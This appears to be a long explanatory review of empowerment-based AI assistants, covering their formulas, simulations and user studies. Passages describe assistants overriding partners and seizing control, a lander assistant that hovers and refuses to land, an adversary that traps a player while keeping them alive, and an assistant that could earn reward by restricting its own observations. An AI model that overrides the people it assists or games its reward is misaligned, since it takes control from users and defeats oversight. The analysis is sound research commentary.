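In the last scene, both characters were in danger at once. When the partner could survive a hit, the assistant dodged its own attacker first and let the partner take the damage, then killed the partner's attacker before dealing with its own. When the partner had one health point left, the assistant sacrificed itself to save them.

In the scenes, the three terms conflict but together produce sensible behaviour. This owes a good deal to the designers, who found the weights by experiment and warn that these might not suit another game. They consider the health rule a shortcut that a longer horizon could replace, but they consider the trust rule strictly necessary. So even a goal-agnostic assistant, which holds no belief about what its partner wants, needs some assumption about how the partner will behave.

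### Three quantities in place of Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm, and require it to obey orders and protect itself, with earlier laws taking precedence. Salge and Polani object that such rules depend on words like "harm", whose meaning people dispute in court. They propose three channel capacities that capture some of the laws' purpose, but don't claim that these are a complete ethics for robots.

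| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Counterpart in Asimov | Meant to secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's empowerment | Partner | Partner | First Law | Protection from harm and obstruction |
| Partner-to-assistant transfer empowerment | Partner | Assistant | Second Law | An assistant that stays within reach and responds reliably |
| Assistant's empowerment | Assistant | Assistant | Third Law | An assistant that keeps working |

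Simulations on a flat floor illustrate each quantity. The resulting maps show how it varies with the assistant's position, and an assistant would move towards the higher values.

A laser bars the person's way but doesn't affect the assistant, whose body can block the beam. The person's empowerment is highest when the assistant stands in front of the laser so that the person can pass, but only if the person is close enough to the barrier to cross it within the horizon. From further away, blocking the beam adds nothing to their empowerment.

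Salge told Quanta Magazine that a person who stands right next to the laser is in effect signalling that they want to cross. The assistant doesn't infer this, and would block the beam just as readily for someone who had stopped there to tie a shoelace. That does little harm when the assistant has nothing else to do, but it matters when the assistant has to choose between two people or two barriers.

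The shutdown simulation illustrates the other two quantities. The partner can stop the assistant by walking up to it, so their influence over it is highest in a ring around them, near the shutdown distance. In a second version, the assistant copies the partner's movements whenever it can see the partner. The partner's influence is then high wherever the assistant has a clear line of sight to them, and highest some distance away, where it can respond without risking shutdown.

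This quantity rewards only consistency. An assistant that always went left when its partner waved right would score as well as one that always went right. Salge and Polani argue that people could learn such regularities and use them to command the assistant with simple gestures. This falls well short of obeying an order, since the partner has to discover what each gesture does.

In 2013, Adrian Leu and colleagues built a physical robot that followed a person while keeping its own empowerment high. It stayed clear of walls and avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person. However, they had programmed it directly to follow the person, and it took no account of the person's empowerment. Salge said in 2017 that the team had not put the full proposal on a real robot because channel capacity was too hard to compute far ahead in a rich environment.

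Combining the three quantities is also difficult. Guckelsberger and colleagues had suggested ranking them, so that the assistant would consider the other two only when its possible actions left the partner equally empowered. Salge and Polani reply that the partner's empowerment nearly always differs slightly between actions, so the other two would almost never affect the choice. They illustrate the problem with a strict ranking using Asimov's laws, under which a robot would let every robot on Earth be destroyed to spare one person a scratch.

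They conjecture that, given a long enough horizon, maximising the partner's empowerment might be enough on its own. An assistant that is broken or unresponsive can't later protect its partner or extend what the partner can do, so the assistant would have a reason to keep itself working. However, long horizons caused a problem in Klyubin and colleagues' maze, where every square had the same empowerment once the horizon was long enough.

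### Who steers whom

The dungeon game rewarded the assistant's influence over its partner, while the 2017 proposal rewards the partner's influence over the assistant. Both rewards will keep the two within reach of each other, but only the 2017 proposal's reward leaves the partner in control.

Only one party at a time can fully control a shared part of the world. In the shutdown simulation, the partner's influence over the assistant's position rises in the same area where the assistant's own influence over that position starts to fall. Salge and Polani therefore prefer to maximise the partner's influence over the assistant, which gives the assistant no incentive to take control away from the person.

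The wheelchair example shows how much can depend on the direction of the middle term. Suppose the chair can turn left or right at a junction, both parties can see which way it goes, and only one of them steers. With the dungeon game's weights, the total is 0.5 × 1 bit = 0.5 if the partner steers. If the assistant steers, the partner's term drops to zero, but the assistant gains 0.3 for its influence over the partner and 0.2 for its own empowerment. The total is again 0.5, so the assistant is indifferent between leaving the controls alone and seizing them. If the middle term instead measures the partner's influence over the assistant, the total is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 when the partner steers and 0.2 when the assistant does.

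An agent can also have influence through another's reactions. If the assistant changes course whenever the person waves, the person can influence it without touching anything, and the assistant can increase that influence by responding more reliably. For the assistant to gain influence over the person in the same way, the person would have to respond reliably to it, which Salge and Polani think people shouldn't have to do.

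The empowerment they calculate is open-loop, so it leaves out reactions within the horizon. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, measure reactions directly, as the channel capacity from one agent's action to another agent's next action. They wanted to stop artificial agents that train together from relying on fixed expectations of one another instead of paying attention. Each agent received its task reward plus this measure of its responsiveness.

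In one task, a speaker sends symbols to guide a listener to one of several landmarks. With three landmarks and three symbols, listeners trained with the extra reward reached the target in 91.1% of episodes, against 92.0% for a standard method of training agents together, so the reward made no real difference. A harder version had six landmarks, five symbols, and obstacles that only the speaker could see. In that version, the extra reward raised the success rate from 40.5% to 61.1% and reduced the share of obstacle hits from 49.4% to 31.1%.

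For larger groups, van der Heiden and colleagues used the joint empowerment of all the agents over the next state, which takes less computation. Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without being told which to take. Joint empowerment raised their success rate from 80.5% to 95.9% and cut collisions from 53.3% to 13.3%.

Because the reward is for potential influence, not effective empowerment, a responsive listener earns it in full even if the speaker keeps sending the same symbol. But an agent can be responsive without knowing which response is useful, and in these experiments it learned that from the task reward. Van der Heiden and colleagues did not test their agents with partners absent from training, such as people.

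### Reversing the sign

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) turned the dungeon assistant into an adversary by making the weight on the player's empowerment negative. The default weights were 0.5 for the adversary's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for the adversary's influence over the player.

With a ranged weapon and these weights, the adversary stayed in its own half of the arena and shot the player only if they entered it. With the negative weight strengthened to −1 and the weight on its own empowerment almost eliminated, it chased the player instead. In a level with remote-controlled turrets, the adversary set off whichever one was aimed at the player's current position.

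In one scenario, on a platform surrounded by lava, an adversary that could push forced the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When it could also heal, it still pushed the player in, but healed them when they were nearly dead, leaving them alive but too weak to get out. The adversary can act on a living player, so keeping them alive preserved its own empowerment while theirs stayed low. With less weight on its own empowerment, it let the player die.

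An observer who saw only the healing might mistake it for help. The case also shows that an agent's own empowerment can include its power over other people, so removing the transfer term from an assistant's score would still leave the assistant some incentive to control its partner.

### From observation to measurement

*Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (Guckelsberger, 2020) describes both dungeon studies as qualitative and observational. The researchers designed each scene, watched what the character did and explained it. This is a reasonable way to start for game designers interested in surprising, believable characters, but it can't establish how often the assistant helps in situations nobody designed for it, or whether partners do better with it than with a character that acts at random. Salge and Polani's maps have the same limitation, and they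 show each of the three quantities separately, not an assistant acting on all three.

A master's thesis at Aalto University, advised by Guckelsberger, tested the dungeon approach quantitatively. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents* covers 39,240 games on 120 maps, with varying rules and three settings of the weights. The player was a program that chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. With the antagonistic setting, the player scored fewer points than alongside a character that moved at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge.

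This is the most direct test of the companion idea in a game, and the result counted against the idea. It doesn't rule out that people would benefit, or that other weights would work. One possible reason for the asymmetry is that removing options hinders almost any goal, while extra options help only if they include something the player needs.

Partner empowerment did improve measured outcomes when the task was to keep out of people's way. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to cross a space shared with five simulated people. They rewarded it for reaching its destination safely and for keeping a learned estimate of the people's empowerment high. That empowerment drops when the robot blocks people or moves erratically. The people took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their destinations,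 versus 10.7 seconds around a robot trained with a leading navigation method. They also took 9.1 seconds when the robot was invisible to them, so the new robot barely delayed them.

The robot itself needed 10.9 seconds instead of 10.6, because it sometimes waited to let people pass. Thirty volunteers, each steering one figure in a simulator, also gave it the highest ratings for social behaviour. However, these people could all have reached their destinations without the robot, and it is harder to open a path that someone could not take alone.

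## Opening paths for a partner: the first tests against goal inference

In 2020, Du and colleagues introduced Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), a method that trains an assistant to help a partner who can't reach a goal alone. They compared AvE with goal inference in a simulated grid, then tried it with 20 people playing a video game. As far as they knew, nobody had successfully used empowerment to assist real users before.

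### The reward and a cheap substitute for empowerment

An AvE assistant learns from a reward with two parts:

R(s_a, s_h) = R_task(s_a, s_h) + c · E(s_h).

Here s_a is the assistant's state, s_h is the partner's state, and E(s_h) is the assistant's estimate of the partner's empowerment. R_task covers what the assistant should do regardless of the partner's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The coefficient c ≥ 0 sets the weight on the partner's empowerment. The assistant has no model of how the partner chooses actions, and treats the effects of those actions as part of how its environment changes.

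Estimating E is the computationally demanding part. In a small grid, the assistant can count the states a partner might reach. But the video game has continuous positions and speeds, and the assistant needed a fresh estimate at every step while someone was playing. Du and colleagues therefore simulated several short runs of random actions from the current state and used the variance of their end states as a substitute for E. Counting distinct end states would be useless because no two runs end in exactly the same place.

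The variance tracks empowerment only if noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions. In the bell-curve formula given earlier, ½ log₂(1 + P/N), P is the variance due to actions and N is the variance due to noise, so the total variance of outcomes is P + N. If N is the same in every state, a state with more variance must have a larger P, and so more empowerment. But if N varies, an assistant that goes by variance can prefer a state with less empowerment. For example, it would prefer a state with P = 3 and N = 15, which has a variance of 18 and an empowerment of 0.13 bits, to a state with P = 15 and N = 1, which has a variance of 16 and an empowerment of 2 bits.

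A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper gave a more alarming example, in which a powered wheelchair tries to empower its occupant at a busy road. Using the pedestrian crossing almost always ends on the far side, whereas crossing through traffic could end in many ways, so a measure based on the variance of outcomes favours the traffic. Du and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that noise which differs between states can make the measure misleading.

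Variance also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Someone who can end up 5 metres to the left or right has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25. Someone who can reach three spots a metre apart has 1.585 bits and a variance of 0.67.

To check this substitute, Du and colleagues compared the variance with known empowerment values for a swinging pendulum. Both were highest when the pendulum stood upright and low when it had too little energy to swing over the top. This supports using variance in place of empowerment for one simple system. Another reviewer still doubted that the result should be called empowerment, and the game results are evidence about variance, not channel capacity.

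### Moving blocks out of the way

In the grid, a simulated partner heads straight for a goal square, but heavy blocks stand in the way. The assistant can shift a block to any free neighbouring square. It sees the blocks and the partner but not the goal. To estimate the partner's empowerment, it samples 1,000 possible paths and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of partner and blocks. Its only assumption about the partner's behaviour is that they can step into any free neighbouring square.

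The goal-inference assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after each of the partner's moves. Du and colleagues gave it either two candidates or every square in the grid. With two candidates, they also tested what happened when the true goal was missing from the list. They ran 100 trials of each set-up with random goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the partner had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The partner began either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each side.

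| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.10 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal listed | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |
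| Variance substitute | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |

Goal inference is clearly better when the list of possible goals is short and correct. It frees the partner every time, and a trip from the centre takes about half as many steps as with the empowerment assistant. The empowerment assistant doesn't know which way the partner is heading, so it may well clear the wrong side first.

With a wrong or very long list, goal inference fails in about half of the trials from the centre. The mean of 2.27 steps in the table excludes these failures. Counting each failure as the full 1,000 steps would raise the mean to about 501.

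The failures come from where the assistant puts the blocks. While it is mistaken or unsure about the goal, it may clear a path by moving a block onto the square the partner wants to reach. The partner walks up to the block and stops. Because the partner is no longer moving, the assistant gets no new evidence about the goal and leaves the block there until time runs out.

The empowerment assistant doesn't rely on a list of possible goals, so errors in such a list can't mislead it. It has a reason to move a block beside the partner because the block removes one of the places they could go. Du and colleagues note that when the goal-inference assistant gets stuck, switching to empowerment would free it too. The variance substitute is less accurate and occasionally blocked the goal, which explains its one failure from the corner.

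This deadlock is partly due to the simulated partner, who waits silently forever. A person would probably push at the block or complain. A better inference method might also treat standing still beside a block as a clue. Some goal-inference methods can also handle a long list of goals, as Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building assistant later showed with a vastly larger set. The grid does show the effect of each kind of mistake. If a two-goal list is right nine times in ten, the figures for the centre imply a 95.5% success rate, compared with 100% for an assistant that always takes a couple of steps longer.

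The task also suits empowerment unusually well. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues pointed out that in both of their test environments, having more reachable states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. In the grid, the goal could be anywhere and no square was dangerous, so almost any newly opened square might be the one the partner needed.

### Landing a spacecraft together

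The second environment was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags, whose position changes from game to game. Players find it very hard because the craft moves fast and responds sharply. The assistant and the partner steer the same craft, an arrangement called shared autonomy.

Du and colleagues built on a 2018 method by Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine. The assistant learns how much reward to expect from each thruster setting, and overrides the partner only when the partner's choice looks worse than the best one by more than a set margin. It receives the craft's position, speed and tilt, whether the craft is touching the ground, and the partner's last 20 inputs, but no information about the flags.

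Two versions of this assistant received a reward for landing at the right site. One also received the variance bonus, computed from ten random runs at each state and multiplied by c = 0.001. Du and colleagues chose that value by trying coefficients from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots.

So the lander assistant was less goal-agnostic than the one in the grid. A reviewer observed that an assistant can learn to guess a hidden site from its partner's inputs if it has a record of them and is rewarded for reaching the site. Both versions could do this. The study therefore tests whether the bonus improves an assistant that may already be inferring goals implicitly, not whether empowerment can replace inference.

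The simulated pilots were damaged copies of a program that landed successfully 58.2% of the time. Each percentage below is an average over ten training runs, using whichever trained assistant worked best with that pilot.

| Pilot's fault | Alone | Assistant without bonus | Assistant with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
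| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that made random errors. The ordinary assistant had made that pilot's performance slightly worse. The bonus made no real difference for the pilot that repeated its actions.

For the study with people, Du and colleagues first trained each assistant for 500 games with the repeating pilot. The 20 participants, aged 21 to 49, had 25 practice games, then played 50 games with each assistant while it kept learning. Varying the order of the assistants partly controlled for people improving with practice. Nobody told the participants how the assistants differed.

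People landed the craft successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary assistant and 33% with the one that received the bonus. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.0001). The recordings that Du and colleagues published show that the assistant with the bonus helped by slowing and steadying the craft, which gave people time to steer. The ordinary assistant sometimes let the craft build up too much speed, or seized control and crashed it.

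It is less clear that people felt more in control, which is supposed to be the point of the method. Participants rated seven statements about each assistant from 1 to 7. When researchers test seven differences at once, one may look meaningful by chance, so Du and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. After the correction, only one difference was statistically significant: people agreed more strongly that the assistant with the bonus had made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55, corrected p = 0.007).

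The ratings for having sufficient control were 4.7 and 3.6, a larger gap, but the ratings varied more and the corrected p-value was 0.175. The difference in how often people felt that the assistant overrode useful inputs was also not significant after correction. Several comments described getting more stability in return for less control over the side thrusters. When asked which assistant they preferred, people most often gave the strongest possible answer in favour of the one with the bonus, but the average was only 4.9.

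The study compared two assistants but had no condition in which people flew alone, so it didn't measure how much either one helped overall. Later lander studies included one. In *To the Noise and Back* (2023), 17 people rated an assistant of a different design above flying unaided. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people landed successfully in 14% of games alone, 68.2% with a constantly active assistant, and 91.7% when the assistant intervened selectively. These rates are not directly comparable with the 33%, since the assistants, training and participants differed. But they show that an assistant can do far better in this game without an empowerment bonus, and that intervening selectively can improve results as well as preserve control.

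### Why the assistant may refuse to land

The result depended heavily on c. As Du and colleagues raised c, the assistant concentrated more on keeping the craft stable. When c was too high, the assistant overrode the partner and kept the craft hovering, so it never landed.

In mid-air, random thrusts can carry the craft in many directions, so the end states vary widely. Close to the ground, most runs soon end in much the same place, and once the craft has landed the game is over. Every step towards the flags therefore lowers the bonus. A simple calculation shows when hovering wins. Suppose landing earns 100 once, hovering has a variance of 10 at every step, and γ = 0.99. Hovering indefinitely is worth

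10c / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000c,

leaving aside the penalty for running out of time. With c = 0.001, that comes to 1, and the assistant should land. With any c above 0.1, it should stay in the air.

A more accurate estimate of empowerment wouldn't fix this, because a landed craft offers its pilot no further influence. The partner wants to end up in a state with low empowerment, like the passenger on the flight home. The same term in the reward produces both the steadying that helped people and the hovering that kept them from landing. Du and colleagues had to measure successful landings to find a value of c that gave the steadying without the hovering, so they had to know what the pilots were trying to do.

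In Salge and Polani's terms, the bonus also doesn't reward the partner's influence over the assistant. Partner and assistant share one craft, and the random runs measure how freely it can move, whoever is steering, so an assistant that ignores its partner and hovers still collects the full bonus. In the study, the rule against unnecessary overrides protected the partner's control, as did the landing reward, which the assistant could earn only by paying some attention to the partner, who could see the flags.

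### Counting the partner's choices

Du and colleagues' estimate requires the assistant to simulate the partner's possible actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, proposed to measure a partner's choice from states alone, so that the assistant needs to watch only where the partner goes. They defined it in three ways:

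- Discrete choice is the number of states the partner can reach in n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the partner's state n steps later. It gives less weight to states the partner rarely reaches.
- Immediate choice is a one-step version of entropic choice, which is much cheaper to estimate.

Suppose a partner stands at a shut door and can either stay or step back. The partner's discrete choice over one step is 2, and opening the door raises it to 3. If the partner is equally likely to pick each option, entropic choice rises from 1 bit to 1.585 bits.

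Entropic choice leaves out actions, so it keeps only the first term of mutual information, H(S′) − H(S′ | A). The two measures are equal in a deterministic world, where the second term is zero, but in a noisy world entropic choice also counts outcomes the partner did not cause. The variance measure had the same weakness, which is why it favoured crossing through traffic.

Entropic choice also depends on what the partner tends to do. If the partner in the example goes through the open door nine times in ten and otherwise stays or steps back equally often, their entropic choice is 0.57 bits. That is lower than when they wavered in front of the shut door, even though opening it gave them what they wanted. Discrete choice avoids this error, but it gives a state the partner will almost never reach the same weight as any other. Immediate choice measures only the next step, so it can undervalue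 a narrow passage, which offers few next steps even if it leads to a large room.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested these measures on simulated partners who depended on an assistant's help. In small grids, the assistant could open a door for its partner, or had to cope with a dead end. Other tests included a foraging game and a game of tag in which the assistant could protect its partner from pursuers. The assistant never received the partner's reward, but it performed about as well as assistants explicitly trained to cooperate, and sometimes better. One plausible reason is that a partner's choice changes at almost every step, whereas a task reward may arrive only at the end.

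The tag game extends the evidence beyond clearing obstacles, because the threat comes from other agents who move and react. But a partner who can run in any direction is also hard to catch, so having more reachable states again coincided with more success.

### More blocks

Du and colleagues' grids held only a few blocks. In 2024, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeated the task with two, five, seven and ten blocks. With two, AvE eventually matched the paper's new method and learned faster. With five or more, it did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random. Goal inference also failed on the harder grids, so the advantage it had with a short, correct list of candidate goals did not carry over.

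AvE's reliance on random simulation is the likely cause. The number of possible futures grows so fast with each added block and step that a limited sample shows little about which move would help. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) made similar grids harder by adding a bystander, who sometimes lost influence as the partner gained it.

The method that worked when there were ten blocks estimates effective empowerment. It learns from experience how much information the partner's actual actions give about what happens later, rather than simulating random futures.

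## Influence the partner actually exerts

A hiker on a mountain peak can take any of four trails, each leading down to a different village. Empowerment depends only on where the trails could take the hiker, so it is 2 bits at the peak. Effective empowerment also depends on which trails the hiker actually takes. If they choose a trail at random on every trip, their effective empowerment is also 2 bits. If they take the north trail 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, it is 1.36 bits, and if they always take the north trail, it is zero.

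Ji and colleagues describe a hiker who stays on the peak when maximising empowerment, but walks down by a different route each time when maximising effective empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, they trained a simulated walking robot for each objective, counting only its influence over the position of a ball. The policy trained for empowerment took the robot to the ball and kept it close by. The skills trained for effective empowerment then kicked the ball in different directions.

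An assistant can't choose its partner's route, but it can change which routes are open. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the east trail, one of four available to a hiker. Clearing it raises the hiker's empowerment from log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It raises their effective empowerment, the influence they actually exert, only if they would sometimes go east.

### Why use actual behaviour

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Vivek Myers, Evan Ellis and colleagues, makes effective empowerment the assistant's objective. Empowerment is hard to estimate because it is a maximum over everything the partner might do, including actions no one has observed. An assistant can estimate effective empowerment using only records of what its partner actually does.

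Myers and colleagues also argue that actual behaviour is a better guide to what is useful. People mostly act in ways that serve their purposes, so an assistant that gives those actions more effect should help them reach the states they want, rather than all states equally. The partner's goals therefore shape the assistant's reward, even though the assistant never estimates those goals.

At each step t, the method measures how much the partner's current action, A_t, reveals about a later state, S⁺. The number of steps until S⁺ is random, with an average set by γ, so γ = 0.9 means looking about ten steps ahead. The assistant maximises the expected value of

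Σ γ^t · I(A_t; S⁺ | s_t),

with both parties acting as they normally do. Because the sum covers the whole interaction, the assistant may do something that gains nothing now but gives the partner more influence later. When Myers and colleagues made the assistant consider only the current step, it performed far worse.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the influence a person's behaviour generates, or their effective empowerment, cannot exceed their empowerment, and the gap can be large. Someone who has never used their office fire exit gets no effective empowerment from it, so an assistant guided by this measure alone would have no reason to keep the exit clear. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* that estimates based on an agent's current behaviour can fall far below the maximum it could achieve.

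Effective empowerment is also zero when the partner is predictable, because the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of their actions. Someone who leaves work at five every day and walks home by the same route has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, even though they get exactly what they want. The assistant is rewarded only when an observer who knows the situation still can't be sure what the partner will do. That uncertainty may come from goals that change from day to day or from indecision, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

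The measure also does not depend on whether people get the results they intended. Suppose someone swaps the signposts on the peak, so that hikers always arrive at a different village from the one they chose. Their choices still determine where they end up, and a hiker who chooses at random still has 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which relabelling the outcomes leaves every goal unmet but does not change the information.

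### Turning two predictions into a reward

In Myers and colleagues' method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), the assistant watches its partner act and learns to predict what happens later, both with and without knowing the partner's current action. If knowing the action makes the prediction much better, the action influenced what happened.

The assistant first collects experience alongside its partner. Each record holds a state, the two parties' actions and a state that occurred some random number of steps later. Three neural networks then turn parts of these records into lists of numbers called representations:

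- φ(s, a, h) represents the current state s, the assistant's action a and the partner's action h.
- φ′(s, a) represents the same situation without the partner's action.
- ψ(g) represents a later state g.

ESR uses contrastive learning because predicting a later state in full would be difficult, particularly when the assistant sees the world as images. The networks learn to match each situation in a batch of records with its own later state, by scoring that pair higher than the situation paired with any other later state in the batch. The score is the inner product of two representations, which is calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

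After enough training, φ(s, a, h) · ψ(g) approximates the logarithm of how much likelier g is after this situation and these actions than it is in general. The score φ′(s, a) · ψ(g) does the same without the partner's action. Subtracting one from the other cancels the general frequency of g and leaves the assistant's reward:

r = [φ(s, a, h) − φ′(s, a)] · ψ(g) ≈ log [P(g | s, a, h) / P(g | s, a)] + constant.

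The average of this logarithm is the mutual information between the partner's action and the later state. The constant adds the same amount to every step, so it doesn't change which policy is best as long as the assistant can't affect the number of steps.

In the wheelchair example, suppose the chair turns the wrong way one time in ten and the person pushes left and right equally often. They push left and the chair goes left. The predictor that knows about the push gave this outcome a probability of 0.9, while the other gave it 0.5, so the reward is log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.848. When the chair turns the wrong way, the reward is log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = −2.322. The average is

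0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits.

This equals the chair's channel capacity, because an even split between left and right conveys the most information. If the person pushed left nine times in ten, the average would be only 0.211 bits in the same chair. An assistant that repaired the steering would raise the average in either case.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the assistant to earn this reward. The assistant gathers more experience with its new policy, updates the predictors and repeats the cycle. Both predictors take the assistant's action as an input, which keeps its effects separate from the partner's. Removing this input made learning worse, especially in harder tasks.

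ESR needs no list of goals and no model of how the partner chooses, but it must observe the partner's actions, which may be difficult outside a game. It also learns by trial and error while the partner is present. Myers and colleagues note that the method assumes both parties see the same state, and they warn that an assistant that could restrict its own observations might earn reward that way instead of by helping.

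### Average and largest influence

Myers and colleagues also give a geometric interpretation of their objective, which is incorrect as stated. Mutual information is the average divergence between the outcome of each action and the average outcome, weighted by how often the partner takes each action. They equate it with the divergence between the average outcome and the farthest outcome the partner can produce.

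The difference can be large. For the person who pushes left nine times in ten, the average outcome is an 82–18 split between left and right. A left push produces a 90–10 split, only 0.036 bits away from that average. A right push, which is rare, produces a 10–90 split, 1.786 bits away. The mutual information is

0.9 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 1.786 = 0.211 bits,

about an eighth of the largest divergence. The two numbers agree only when the person's mix of actions achieves the channel's capacity, because every action they use is then equally far from the average. Ji and colleagues' theorem on the geometry of empowerment includes this condition.

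The error doesn't affect training, because ESR's reward estimates the weighted average, but it gives a misleading picture of the assistant. Myers and colleagues describe the assistant as enlarging the set of futures that its partner can reach, which fits empowerment better than effective empowerment. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment may make a frequent choice matter slightly more, even if a rare choice then matters much less.

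### Blocks and kitchens

In Du and colleagues' block-moving task, ESR outperformed AvE and goal inference when there were five or more blocks, even though the goal-inference assistant had a model of how the grid works. ESR also outperformed a method that inferred a reward function from the partner's behaviour.

The second test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which players carry ingredients to pots and deliver finished dishes. The partner was a program trained to imitate human players, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The numbers below are average game rewards in three kitchens.

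| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest average score in every kitchen, but the random assistant is the fairest comparison because AvE and reward inference did so badly. Reward inference matched the random assistant in two kitchens and scored well below it in Cramped Room. ESR beat the random assistant by 21%, 40% and 32% in the three kitchens. These gains are worthwhile, though much smaller than ESR's eighteenfold advantage over AvE in Cramped Room.

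The low scores of AvE and reward inference show how easily an assistant can get in the way. In a small kitchen, a badly placed assistant blocks its partner, while one that moves at random tends not to stay in the way for long. The table shows that ESR beats one method of inferring rewards, but not that it beats goal inference in general. Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building assistant used a more capable method.

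In one recorded game in Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another onion to it. A second pot was already nearly full, and finishing it might have produced a dish sooner, but Myers and colleagues explain that following the partner's lead gave the partner's action more effect. This is useful if the partner chose the empty pot for a reason, but less so if they hadn't noticed the other one.

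All of these partners were simulated. A program trained on recorded play doesn't get annoyed, change its habits on purpose or learn to exploit the assistant. Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and the partner's reward, but only under strong assumptions about the partner's possible goals. The experiments show that the method can work with a fixed kind of partner after a good deal of practice, which people would have little patience for.

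### Writing the predictable part of a program

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) avoid the practice by training their assistant on existing text. The assistant is a large language model (LLM), which predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept or reject each suggestion before writing more.

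Coding assistants often start well and then write too much. A programmer accepts a large block of code, discovers that it rests on a wrong assumption and spends time fixing it. The assistant could ask what the programmer wants, but frequent questions interrupt the programmer's work. Ellis and colleagues want the assistant to write the routine parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

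Their method, called Empower, chooses which pieces of text to use for training. It takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point. The text before the cut becomes the assistant's input, and some of the text after it becomes the suggestion the assistant should learn to make. An LLM reads on from the cut and assigns each token a probability. The suggestion ends at the last point where

−log₂ P(suggestion | text before it) < η.

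The left-hand side is the surprisal of the whole suggestion, the sum of its tokens' surprisals. A token with probability 1 adds nothing, and one with probability one half adds 1 bit. The designers choose the threshold η.

Suppose a programmer has written `numbers = [int(x) for x in`, the start of a line that reads numbers from the user. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each row groups several tokens.

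| What the programmer wrote next | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `input()` | 0.96 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| `.split()]` | 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.133 |
| line break | 0.97 | 0.044 | 0.177 |
| `numbers.sort()` | 0.25 | 2.000 | 2.177 |
| line break | 0.97 | 0.044 | 2.221 |
| `print(numbers[0])` | 0.20 | 2.322 | 4.543 |

Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 with simulated programmers. At that value, the suggestion ends after the first line break. The assistant finishes the line that reads the numbers and leaves the programmer to decide what to do with them, which could plausibly be sorting them, adding them up or finding the largest.

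The LLM that assigns the probabilities is given only the code written so far, not the programming problem. A continuation therefore has to be likely across the many programs that begin the same way. Ellis and colleagues treat this as helping without inferring the person's intention, but they prompted their assistant models to infer what the person wanted next. A model that predicts what people write may also represent their intentions implicitly.

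### From effective empowerment to a threshold

The rule relies on a simple upper bound. Let A be the next token the programmer writes and F the text that comes later. Given the text so far,

I(A; F) = H(A) − H(A | F) ≤ H(A).

If the next token is nearly certain, the entropy H(A) is close to zero, and so is the programmer's effective empowerment over the later text. Typing that token takes work but gives the programmer almost no influence over the program, so the assistant can type it instead.

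Finding the entropy H(A) exactly would require knowing every token this programmer might write and its probability. Ellis and colleagues use an LLM's probabilities instead, and estimate the entropy from the single token that appears. A token with probability 0.5 gives an estimate of 1 bit. The estimate is rough because it can be too high when the programmer makes an unusual choice and too low when they make a common one.

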